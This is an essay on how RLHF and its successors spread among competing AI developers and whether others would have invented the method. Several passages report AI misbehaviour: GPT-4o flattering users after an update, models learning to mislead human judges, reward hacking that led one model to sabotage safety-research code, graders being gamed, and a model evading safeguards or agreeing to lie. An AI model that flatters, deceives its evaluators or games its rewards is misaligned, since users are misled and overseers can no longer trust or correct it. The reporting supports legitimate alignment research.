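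The best-known example is UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from open and commercial models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how it became training data for the chatbot Zephyr. GPT-4 scored every answer on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. The top-scoring answer was treated as preferred, and one chosen at random from the other three as rejected. This produced about 61,000 training pairs without any human comparisons.

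GPT-4 rather than people did the judging for Zephyr, so its developers were not strictly using RLHF. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so its labellers' preferences could still influence Zephyr indirectly. According to Lambert, UltraFeedback was arguably still the best dataset for open preference training a year later, and distilling data from commercial models had become common among developers of open ones.

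OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. In January 2025 it told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this, but declined to give details. Such a rule is difficult to enforce because a company that sells a chatbot's answers has to show them to customers, who can then copy them.

Distillation fits none of the three explanations well. The company being copied has not published its method or agreed to share it. Competition matters mainly because it gives one company a reason to copy and the other a reason to object.

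### What the leading developers stopped publishing

OpenAI's openness about training ended soon after ChatGPT. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, a year after the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI wrote that it had fine-tuned the model with RLHF but gave no details of the training method, the data or the model's size. It cited both the "competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. Its mention of competition is the clearest evidence that rivalry restricted the spread of knowledge about the method. Sutskever had foreseen in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open.

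Google DeepMind followed a similar course. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company had made its approval process for papers stricter and was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. This is much less restrictive than not publishing at all, but six months is a long time in a field where companies release new models every few months.

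Lambert wrote that by late 2026, developers of the most complex models had not released full details of how they trained them. He said leading laboratories still treated human preference data as a competitive advantage to protect, which Bai and colleagues had hoped to prevent. Outsiders cannot check whether a chatbot's behaviour matches the instructions its labellers received. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, does not explain how the company turns those aims into instructions for labellers.

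Fuller accounts now come mostly from developers that release their models for download. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole procedure for Tülu 3, a model trained in three stages, one of which used about a million preference pairs. DeepSeek described the training of its R1 model in *Nature*, including the 147,000 hours of processor time that the RL stage took. Lambert notes that the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 series and one from Xiaomi were then trained in much the same way. All three companies are Chinese competitors, so rivalry does not always stop companies from publishing. A company trying to catch up, or wanting others to build on its models, has more to gain from being open than one with a lead to protect.

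The secrecy also came too late to stop RLHF from spreading. By March 2023 anyone could read the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers, and Anthropic had released comparisons that others could use to practise the method. But competitors could no longer learn as easily how OpenAI had improved the method since those papers.

### Joint safety work in 2025

Leading developers continued to cooperate in other ways. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each company gave the other access with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that nearly all the models it tested, including its own, sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while its own models answered more questions and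 got more of them wrong.

This was cooperation between direct competitors, and both published results unflattering to their own products. But they exchanged test results, whereas the researchers in 2017 had developed a training method together. Neither company had to explain how it collected comparisons or trained its reward models. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid using the model to build competing products. Anthropic said access for safety testing could continue.

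A joint position paper from July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, similarly did not disclose how the companies involved trained their models. In it, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations urged developers to preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning, because that reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave.

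## What developers train with in 2026, and whether a safety method is what spread

Anthropic and Google still reported training on preference data in 2026, DeepSeek had replaced most of it, and OpenAI did not mention it. All four also used other kinds of feedback, some of which need no human judge. This makes it less clear than in 2023 what counts as using RLHF, and whether the parts companies kept are the ones that make AI systems safer.

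### What companies report about human preferences

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, and enforcement began in August 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" without specifying whether people or AI systems expressed the preferences. But the company wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection". Anthropic therefore very probably still uses human comparisons, though it did not say how many or describe its reward model.

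Google was more explicit, listing "human-preference data" for the Gemini 3 Pro family, the generation before Gemini 4, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). It reported the same for Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download, but disclosed little else. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, gave Google zero for explaining how it acquires data. Google had mentioned human preferences but otherwise answered that it used "most of" the usual methods.

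OpenAI published less about preferences than either. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers RL that teaches the model to reason before answering. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web pages, text from older GPT models, users' conversations and examples of professional work. Neither document mentions preference comparisons. The EU form has no question about them, so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them.

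*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese model that anyone can download, describes the clearest departure from RLHF. It says that tasks whose answers are hard to check had traditionally needed "extensive human annotation" to train a reward model. The developers dropped that reward model and had the language model grade answers itself, using only a small set of human annotations.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes training another Chinese open-weight model with a mix of fixed rules and two kinds of learned reward model. The developers also added answers written by human experts, because training only on model-written answers tended to make the style wordy and formulaic.

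The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, has graded the EU summaries from A+ to F. The table shows those grades alongside what each developer disclosed about preferences.

| Model | What the developer reported | AIAL's grades for transparency and usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Preference data in RL | C, D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Human-preference data | C+, C |
| GPT-6 Astra | No mention of preference data | C+, D+ |
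| DeepSeek-V4 | Few human annotations, no conventional reward model | D+, D+ |
| GLM-5 | Mixed rewards and human-written answers | Not listed |

The grades cover the whole summary, so GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher on transparency than Claude Opus 5 even though its summary omitted preferences. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* counted 80 published summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

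The term RLHF is still used as loosely as it was in 2023. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses the term for RL against an existing public reward model, with no new human labels. The recipe takes its prompts from the comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022 but does not use the choices people made in them. Any human judgement in that stage came only through the reward model.

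Human comparisons also influence developers through public rankings. For the Code Arena leaderboard, software developers pick the better of two models' attempts at the same web page. The Chinese model Kimi K3 entered in first place with a preliminary Elo score of 1,679, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A company that wants a high rank has a reason to please human judges whether or not it trains on their choices.

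### AI judges with written principles

*Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2022 paper, kept most of the 2017 design but replaced the human judges with an AI. A model that Anthropic had already trained to be helpful answered harmful requests, criticised its answers according to a written principle, and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced pairs of answers to more harmful requests, and the AI judge picked the better answer in each pair according to one of 16 principles.

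The judge outputs a probability, which can be used directly in the 2017 loss. If the judge gives answer A a 60% chance of being better, then $\mu_1$ is 0.6 and $\mu_2$ is 0.4. With reward scores of 3 for A and 2 for B, the loss is 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 1.31, or about 0.71.

Anthropic trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these AI comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then ran RL as before. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it more often explained its objections instead of evading the question.

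People can read and debate 16 principles much more easily than tens of thousands of separate choices, which is the attraction for safety. But an AI judge may overlook the same faults as the model it is judging.

### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model but removes both the separate reward model and the RL stage. It relies on the formula given earlier for the policy that would maximise the reward minus the KL penalty. That formula gives the best policy for any reward, and it also works backwards:

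$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Any policy can therefore be read as the best response to some reward, and the formula recovers that reward from how much more likely the policy makes each answer than the starting model did. The term $c(x)$ would be very hard to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels out. The loss for one comparison is then

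$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, both fractions are 1, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer 148 times as likely as before and the rejected one 1/148 as likely. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the gap is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1. Reward model scores of 3 and 2 give the same gap and the same loss of 0.31, but here the gap is calculated from the language model's own probabilities, without a reward model.

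In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new behaviour that training produces. This matters because, in the Atari experiments, fresh feedback stopped policies from exploiting the reward model. *Rufus-Air* uses RL instead of DPO for a related reason, so that the reward acts on the model's current answers.

### Rewards from automatic checks

RL with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as keeping the objective used in RLHF but replacing the reward model, so the reward $r(x, y)$ might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

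DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO to train the specialist models that it later combined into DeepSeek-V4. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO scores each one by comparing its reward with the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

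*Agentic Large Language Models* calls this an improvement over RLHF because it needs no human feedback. That claim is reasonable for mathematics, where the check is close to the real goal. But the method returns to the hand-written rewards that the 2017 team wanted to get away from. A model can write a program that passes its tests without doing what the user wanted, just as the boat scored points without racing.

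Many requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A model grades each answer against the rubric. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers during training, and RL improves both its answers and its grading.

| Method | Who or what judges | Separate reward model | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 design | People | Yes | Yes |
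| Constitutional AI | An AI model for harm, people for helpfulness | Yes | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation | People or AI models | No | No |
| RL with checked answers | A program | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4's rubrics | The model being trained | No | Yes |

The methods share the loose idea that a system should learn from judgements of its output as well as from examples to imitate, but no part of the 2017 design appears in every row. The last two methods don't use the Bradley–Terry comparison, and the third doesn't use RL.

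### The argument that companies adopted it for profit

The 2017 researchers wanted AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. Companies that adopted their method also got chatbots that customers liked, and there is a good case that this is what the companies cared about.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that alignment was a better investment than a larger model. Lambert wrote that the companies that embraced RLHF early "ended up winning out". He described preference training as mostly a matter of style and subtle tastes, with a smaller gain in ability. Google now sells preference training as a service. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a customer supplies prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer, and Gemini learns to favour the preferred kind. A bank could use this to make answers more cautious, or an advertiser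 to make slogans punchier.

The move away from human judges fits the same explanation. DeepSeek justified its new reward system by saying that it performed better and needed little annotation. If developers had valued human comparisons as a form of human control, they would probably have hesitated more before giving them up. This is only suggestive, though, because Anthropic also replaced human judgements of harm, and it did so to make its assistant less harmful.

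The reply is that a safety method must be commercially worthwhile to spread. A company that loses customers by making its model safer is under pressure to stop, and its competitors have little reason to copy it. Ouyang and colleagues made this point when they warned about high alignment taxes. On this view, the profit motive helped, because it brought RLHF to companies that would never have adopted it for safety alone.

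Some evidence supports the reply. Many developers that adopted the method used it for safety as well as for commercial purposes. DeepMind trained Sparrow to follow rules, Meta built a separate reward model for safety, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the later stages of its training aim to instill the values in its published constitution. This work would have been harder for a developer that had never built a pipeline for training on preferences.

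The reply is weakest where it assumes that the profitable part of the method is also the safe part. The two overlap a good deal, since customers dislike chatbots that insult them or get caught inventing facts. But customers are much less likely to complain about a fault that they enjoy or cannot see.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into such a fault after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users quickly found that the model praised poor ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

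OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch and launched the model anyway.

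This was feedback on single answers instead of a choice between two, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the new reward. Whatever the exact cause, users' approval in the trial favoured releasing the worse model, and a company competing for customers would normally want to increase that approval. Once people could see the mistake, the public reaction pushed OpenAI to correct it, so commercial pressure also helped to fix the problem.

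Research on users suggests that the problem is more general. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments, about 2,400 people read or discussed advice on personal conflicts. Those who got flattering advice became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again. The experiments did not test how the models had become flattering, but they show that a reward based on approval would favour flattery.

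Training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong habit. Suppose people pick the flattering answer 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts this into a score gap of 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.2/0.05}$, or about 55. A model that flattered users in 10% of its answers before training would do so in about 86% afterward. Real training does not go this far, and developers can add a reward that opposes flattery. But collecting more comparisons from the same people would not remove the bias.

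### Judges who can be fooled and tests that can be gamed

Casper, Davies and colleagues had set out the wider problem in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of more than 250 papers. They separated problems that better engineering might solve from those they thought would affect any version of RLHF. The second group included people's inability to judge difficult work well and the impossibility of representing a diverse society with a single reward. They recommended using RLHF as one safeguard among several.

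Simpler methods such as DPO have since eased some of the engineering problems, but human judges' mistakes have been harder to fix. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes each to check answers about long passages and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's answers, but the model was not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the reading task and from 30% to 48% on programming. Better-paid judges with more time would probably have caught more errors, but they would need even more time for harder tasks. The robot hand of 2017 had misled its judges in the same way, without any intention to deceive.

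Preference training can also hide a fault that began elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. The researchers next applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but often still misbehaved when working as an agent.

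The experiment by MacDiarmid's team shows that RLHF can correct behaviour in the situations it covers without correcting it in others. More varied RLHF prompts helped, as did blocking the cheating in the first place. The team had deliberately taught the cheating, so the experiment does not show how common such behaviour is in released models.

Replacing people with rubrics does not stop reward hacking either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained against a weak automatic grader. As training went on, the model exploited the grader more, and the grader's scores kept rising while those from a separate reference panel levelled off. The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Stiennon's team saw a similar divergence in 2020 with a reward model trained on human choices.

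None of this means that current models behave badly overall. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 evaded safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It also found that, under pressure, the model agreed to lie more often than its recent predecessors when the harm seemed low. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. But both companies changed many parts of training at once, so these figures cannot show how much human preferences contributed.

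### What a count of adopters measures

The number of companies that adopted RLHF is a reasonable measure of how far a result from safety research spread, but a poor measure of how much safer their systems became. Lambert and colleagues pointed to a passage in which Leike's DeepMind team described learning from preferences as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". The method teaches whatever the reward favours, as OpenAI's accident with the reversed sign and Anthropic's helpfulness-only comparisons had shown. A company that trained with a reversed or helpfulness-only reward would still count as an adopter.

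The count can also miss safety work. A developer that replaces human comparisons of harm with written principles seems to be moving away from RLHF, even if its assistant becomes less harmful. DeepSeek-V4 and Constitutional AI both rely on AI judges, but the DeepSeek-V4 report emphasises performance on difficult tasks, while "Constitutional AI" emphasises harmlessness.

A better measure would record what the judges were asked to reward and how the same model behaved with and without that training, including on tasks where people struggle to spot a bad answer. Developers have published a few such comparisons, mostly before 2024 and mostly about which answers people liked. They do not have to include them in their EU summaries.

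## Whether others would have developed the method anyway

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, believes somebody would have built RLHF without him. He published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, and defended it in the discussion underneath. Critics had accused safety researchers of hastening dangerous AI by making language models easier to sell. If others would soon have built the same thing, that accusation is much weaker, but the inventors also deserve somewhat less credit.

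### Christiano's argument

Christiano's first point was that RLHF would matter more commercially over time, giving more people a reason to try it. He wrote that it did not yet matter much to companies' income, because imitation training worked nearly as well. His own team had worked on it "before it was a big deal commercially", and he thought others would have done so once it became one.

Christiano also thought capable people were available to do it, such as John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman already specialised in RL. He had moved to language models because GPT-3 did so well, and Christiano thought he would have done so even without RLHF. Schulman also had similar taste in research, so Christiano expected him to "do this or something else equally good".

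The words "something else" make the claim more likely to be true but harder to test. Christiano accepted that companies might never have adopted RLHF, but he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder techniques worked just as well, not that companies hadn't tried.

On this view, the early work mainly made RLHF arrive sooner. Christiano saw two benefits in this. Researchers could start earlier on the problems RLHF leaves unsolved, and developers would have a clean method with an adjustable reward instead of a collection of improvised fixes. He conceded that the first benefit was smaller than he had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. If the next step had to wait for much larger models, finishing RLHF early saved less time.

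In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about his own effect on AI progress. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But the guess covers his part in OpenAI's early language-model training as well as RLHF, and he gave no calculation for the percentage.

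The guess is also about AI as a whole, not about when RLHF would have arrived without him. If other research had continued at the same pace, RLHF could have arrived two years later and delayed powerful AI by only a few days.

### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who had argued with Christiano over how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT, also rejected the claim that the method was inevitable. He argued that other companies had had a good opportunity to build it since GPT-3 came out, yet only OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic had done so before ChatGPT.

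Habryka put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, so competitors had even longer to act. No clearly independent company had a documented RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. Habryka overlooked DeepMind, but it had too many ties to OpenAI to count as independent.

Habryka found the example of Schulman unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety. He guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully to him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, replying that Schulman "wants to make useful stuff". Neither offered evidence from Schulman himself. Schulman worked at OpenAI throughout and was a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, so his example may show that OpenAI would have found the method without Christiano, but not that another organisation would have.

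Habryka also accused supporters of RLHF of changing their argument. He recalled them telling him, before ChatGPT, that the work might well not happen without them, and that the lack of it could not be a major commercial obstacle because otherwise more people interested in capabilities would already be working on it. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering the details.

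The absence of independent pipelines before ChatGPT is weaker evidence than it looks that others would not have developed the method. Christiano had predicted that they would build it when it mattered commercially, which for most companies was when ChatGPT came out. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had published full descriptions, so nobody had any reason to invent the method again, and there was almost no time to test his prediction.

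Habryka said he would change his mind if other organisations had RLHF teams that did not depend on Christiano's involvement or opinions. No company meets that standard, but several university groups were training language systems on human feedback between 2017 and 2019.

### Human feedback on translations

Translation was an obvious place to try the method, because a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one. Facebook was already asking users to rate its machine translations from one to five stars. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) appeared in July 2017, the month after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, and called translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback". The three researchers, who worked at the University of Maryland and Microsoft Research,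 did not cite the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. They built on earlier research into learning from a single score per answer.

The researchers used no human raters in training. A program scored each translation with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, and then distorted the score to imitate human ratings. It rounded scores to a few levels, skewed some to imitate harsh or generous raters, and added random variation that the researchers had fitted to real ratings of 7,200 sentences. With undistorted scores, RL raised the average BLEU score for German to English from 38.3 to 41.1. When the scores varied as much as real people's did, the improvement was about 30% smaller. The method applied RL to text and modeled human error realistically, but it did not train a reward model to learn what people prefer.

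*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) added that missing part. An earlier attempt to improve translations on a shopping site using 148,000 star ratings from its users had failed, and Kreutzer's team suspected that the ratings were unreliable. They therefore collected careful judgements of 800 translations from university students, 16 of whom rated translations on a five-point scale while 14 chose between pairs. The team trained a reward model on each kind of data, then used it to improve a translation system with RL.

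Kreutzer's group took the Bradley–Terry model for the pairs from the joint 2017 paper, which they cited, but their best result came from ratings and did not use that model. The system started at 27.0 BLEU and reached 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings, compared with 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Students agreed with each other about equally often in both tasks, so comparisons had no advantage in reliability either.

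A reward model trained on 800 translations is unreliable on unusual ones, so they also made the system choose more predictable words during training. This kept its output closer to the translations the reward model had been trained on. OpenAI later handled the same problem with the KL penalty.

Few people were doing this kind of work, which was also Habryka's impression. As late as 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* described the question of how best to learn from real-world human feedback as "scarcely researched".

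### Summaries and conversation

A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt came closest to OpenAI's method. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) built a summarising system called APRIL, the same name that Akrour's group had given its robot-learning method in 2012. A user compared pairs of summaries, a Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into a ranking of all possible summaries, and RL trained a summariser to score well on that ranking. Earlier systems of this kind used each choice only once and needed hundreds of thousands of them. APRIL worked with far fewer choices because a learned ranking could supply as many rewards as training required. The researchers mentioned the 2017 paper as one example of preference-based RL, but they set out to improve a system from translation research in Heidelberg.

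APRIL selected whole sentences from the source documents, and it had to learn afresh for each set of documents. A year later, the same three researchers helped remove the need to relearn. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a general reward model on an existing public collection of 2,500 summaries that crowdworkers had rated. They tried training it to predict each rating directly and, with the loss from the 2017 paper, to predict which summary in a pair had the higher rating. Learning from pairs worked slightly better, the opposite of the result for translations. The reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with less than 0.3 for the standard ROUGE measures.

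Five readers gave the summaries produced by RL against this reward an average of 2.52 out of 3 on 30 news articles, compared with 2.27 for the better of two existing systems. In a second test on 20 articles, summaries trained with the learned reward beat those trained with a ROUGE reward on 75% of the articles and lost on 15%. The trials were small, but the method has all the main steps of RLHF except a KL penalty and new human judgements of the trained system's output. Böhm and colleagues did not cite the 2017 paper, although Gao's earlier work shows that the group knew of it.

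OpenAI published its first results on text in the same month, September 2019. Ziegler and colleagues called the Darmstadt project "concurrent work" and said it examined the learned reward in more detail than their own work did. They saw their contribution as covering a wider range of tasks and using more computation.

Natasha Jaques had developed another part of the method before the joint paper existed. *Sequence Tutor* (2016), which she wrote with Shixiang Gu and others, proposed training a model on existing data and then improving it with RL while limiting how far it moved from the original. The objective was to maximise

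$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{c} - D_{\text{KL}}$$

Multiplying by $c$ gives the average reward minus $c$ times the KL divergence. OpenAI later used the same objective for text, writing $\beta$ instead of $c$. Jaques was then working on music and on molecules that might become drugs. A model that only maximised how easy a molecule was to make would produce long, useless chains of carbon, and the KL penalty prevented this.

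At MIT, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the same penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They thought asking people for explicit judgements, as the 2017 team had done, would not scale, so they calculated rewards from what users did anyway, such as typing more words, sounding cheerful or laughing. Without the penalty, one chatbot learned to ask a question on every turn and fill each reply to its maximum length. Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote normal sentences and became polite and supportive. People rated a chatbot trained on users' sentiment higher than one trained on their upvotes and downvotes, because few users voted. But RL did not raise the quality ratings above those of the original model.

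Jaques later compared the two approaches on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. She said the "key differences" included OpenAI's reward model, an idea she traced to the company's early work on learning from human preferences. Her own system learned from individual reactions and had no model to score new replies. She thought there was a good argument that reward models scale better, since they can produce any number of scores.

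### How close the outside groups came

| Work | Human judgements | Learned reward model | KL penalty | Use of the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequence Tutor*, 2016 | None | No | Yes | Came before it |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated ratings | No | No | Not cited |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | Ratings and comparisons | Yes | No | Source for the comparison formula |
| Gao and colleagues, 2018 | Comparisons | Yes, as a ranking | No | Cited as a related example |
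| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Users' reactions in conversation | No | Yes | Cited as an approach that would not scale |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Ratings, converted into pairs | Yes | No | Not cited |

By September 2019, researchers outside OpenAI and DeepMind had published every major part of the method, though no group had put them all together. This is good evidence for Christiano's view that the idea did not depend on him. The evidence is imperfect because three of these groups cited his paper and a fourth shared three members with one of them. But the work in the first two rows did not draw on his paper, and the Heidelberg and Darmstadt groups were already following their own line of research.

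Habryka's objection is strongest here, because none of these groups applied its method to a large general-purpose language model. OpenAI had GPT-2 and GPT-3, a team that spent more than a year building software, and enough money for tens of thousands of comparisons. A university group that had combined all the parts would still have needed a company to apply the method to such a model. Google had the resources, but in early 2022 it used ratings and filtering for LaMDA without RL. That fits both Habryka's claim that other companies were not building RLHF and Christiano's prediction that people who did not use it would try something cruder.

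Other researchers were also finding ways to avoid RL. Ziegler and colleagues described one group that had learned a reward from people but used it for supervised training, and another that asked people what a chatbot should have said and trained it to imitate the answers. In their history of the method, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick pointed to a different alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour. It is closely related to reward modelling but hardly appears in the literature on RLHF. They attributed this mainly to "the engineering path" by which a stable version emerged.

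It therefore seems very likely that chatbots would have been trained on human judgements in some way without the 2017 team. It is much less certain that the training would have used pairwise comparisons, a separate reward model and RL. Christiano's claim is well supported if "something else equally good" includes ratings and filtering, but less so if it means RLHF itself.

### Whether rivals find what one developer would miss

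A more general argument is that competition helps an industry find new methods. Nobody knows in advance which research will succeed, and a single developer can pursue only a few ideas. Several developers with different managers and opinions will try more of them, and when one succeeds, the others have a strong reason to copy it. On this account, an industry with one laboratory would have fewer safety methods to choose from, even if that laboratory were careful.

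RLHF would support this argument only if the record showed that a laboratory pursued the method because it was separate from its competitors, and that a single organisation with the same people would have dropped or overlooked it. The 2017 project is weak evidence for this, because researchers at the two main competitors did it together. OpenAI's independence may still have helped. Amodei said that many colleagues there doubted the value of safety work, and he was able to pursue it anyway. It is unknown whether managers at Google would have given him and Christiano the same freedom.

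The claim that competition selects methods has better support. Google moved from the ratings approach it used for LaMDA to RLHF only after ChatGPT succeeded, and a company without competitors might have kept its first approach for longer. But a single developer can also try competing methods if its managers want to, as OpenAI did when it trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with a reward model.

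The efficiency argument that Habryka remembered also counts against the idea that commercial rivalry leads companies to good methods quickly. If people focused on capabilities ignored RLHF because they saw no money in it, they were wrong for several years. Meanwhile, a small team with another motive did the work. University researchers, who compete more for publications and reputation than for customers, also added variety.

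This is only one case, and it was recorded because the method succeeded. Nobody has a list of the useful methods that competing laboratories failed to find, or of those that a single laboratory would have found with the same money. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were also not three independent trials, because they shared authors, hired each other's staff and commented on each other's drafts. Their use of the same method therefore partly reflects the same people's opinions. This overlap weakens the case for rivalry, but it does not show that one merged laboratory would have done as well. Researchers who disagreed with their employer could leave and continue their work elsewhere, as the founders of Anthropic did, and a merged laboratory would have removed that option.

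### Three ways the history could have differed

Arguments about inevitability often combine three changes that would have had different effects: no joint project, no publication and no competing laboratories.

Christiano already had a plan and a manager who supported it, so OpenAI would probably have produced a version of the 2017 paper even without the joint project. It would probably have come later, because DeepMind supplied half of the paper's authors. DeepMind might also have produced its own version, since Leike was interested in the same problem. The lack of a joint project would probably have affected the work on language models less, because OpenAI did that work alone. The main uncertainty is whether Leike would have moved to OpenAI and helped lead InstructGPT if he had never worked with its staff.

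The effect of secrecy would have depended on whether OpenAI alone or the whole field practiced it. If only OpenAI had withheld its work, Kreutzer's group could have found the Bradley–Terry model elsewhere, as the Darmstadt group did. Meta could still have learned a full procedure from Anthropic's 2022 paper, although Anthropic's founders had learned much of theirs at OpenAI. If the whole field had stopped publishing, OpenAI itself would have lost access to the KL penalty and the earlier research on preferences. That would probably have delayed the method's invention as well as its spread, and companies would have depended much more on hiring each other's researchers.

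Without competing laboratories, the history would have changed the most, and this case is the hardest to assess. OpenAI's founders set it up to compete with Google, so without that rivalry OpenAI might not have existed to employ Christiano or train GPT-3. The university research and DeepMind's interest in learning from people would still have existed. But a single dominant company could have kept using something like LaMDA's ratings, and it would have had less reason to release a chatbot early.

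Christiano's argument is of little help with that last case. Apart from Schulman, it relies on people elsewhere having a commercial reason to build the method, so anyone who cites it to show that rivalry was unnecessary is already assuming there were rivals.
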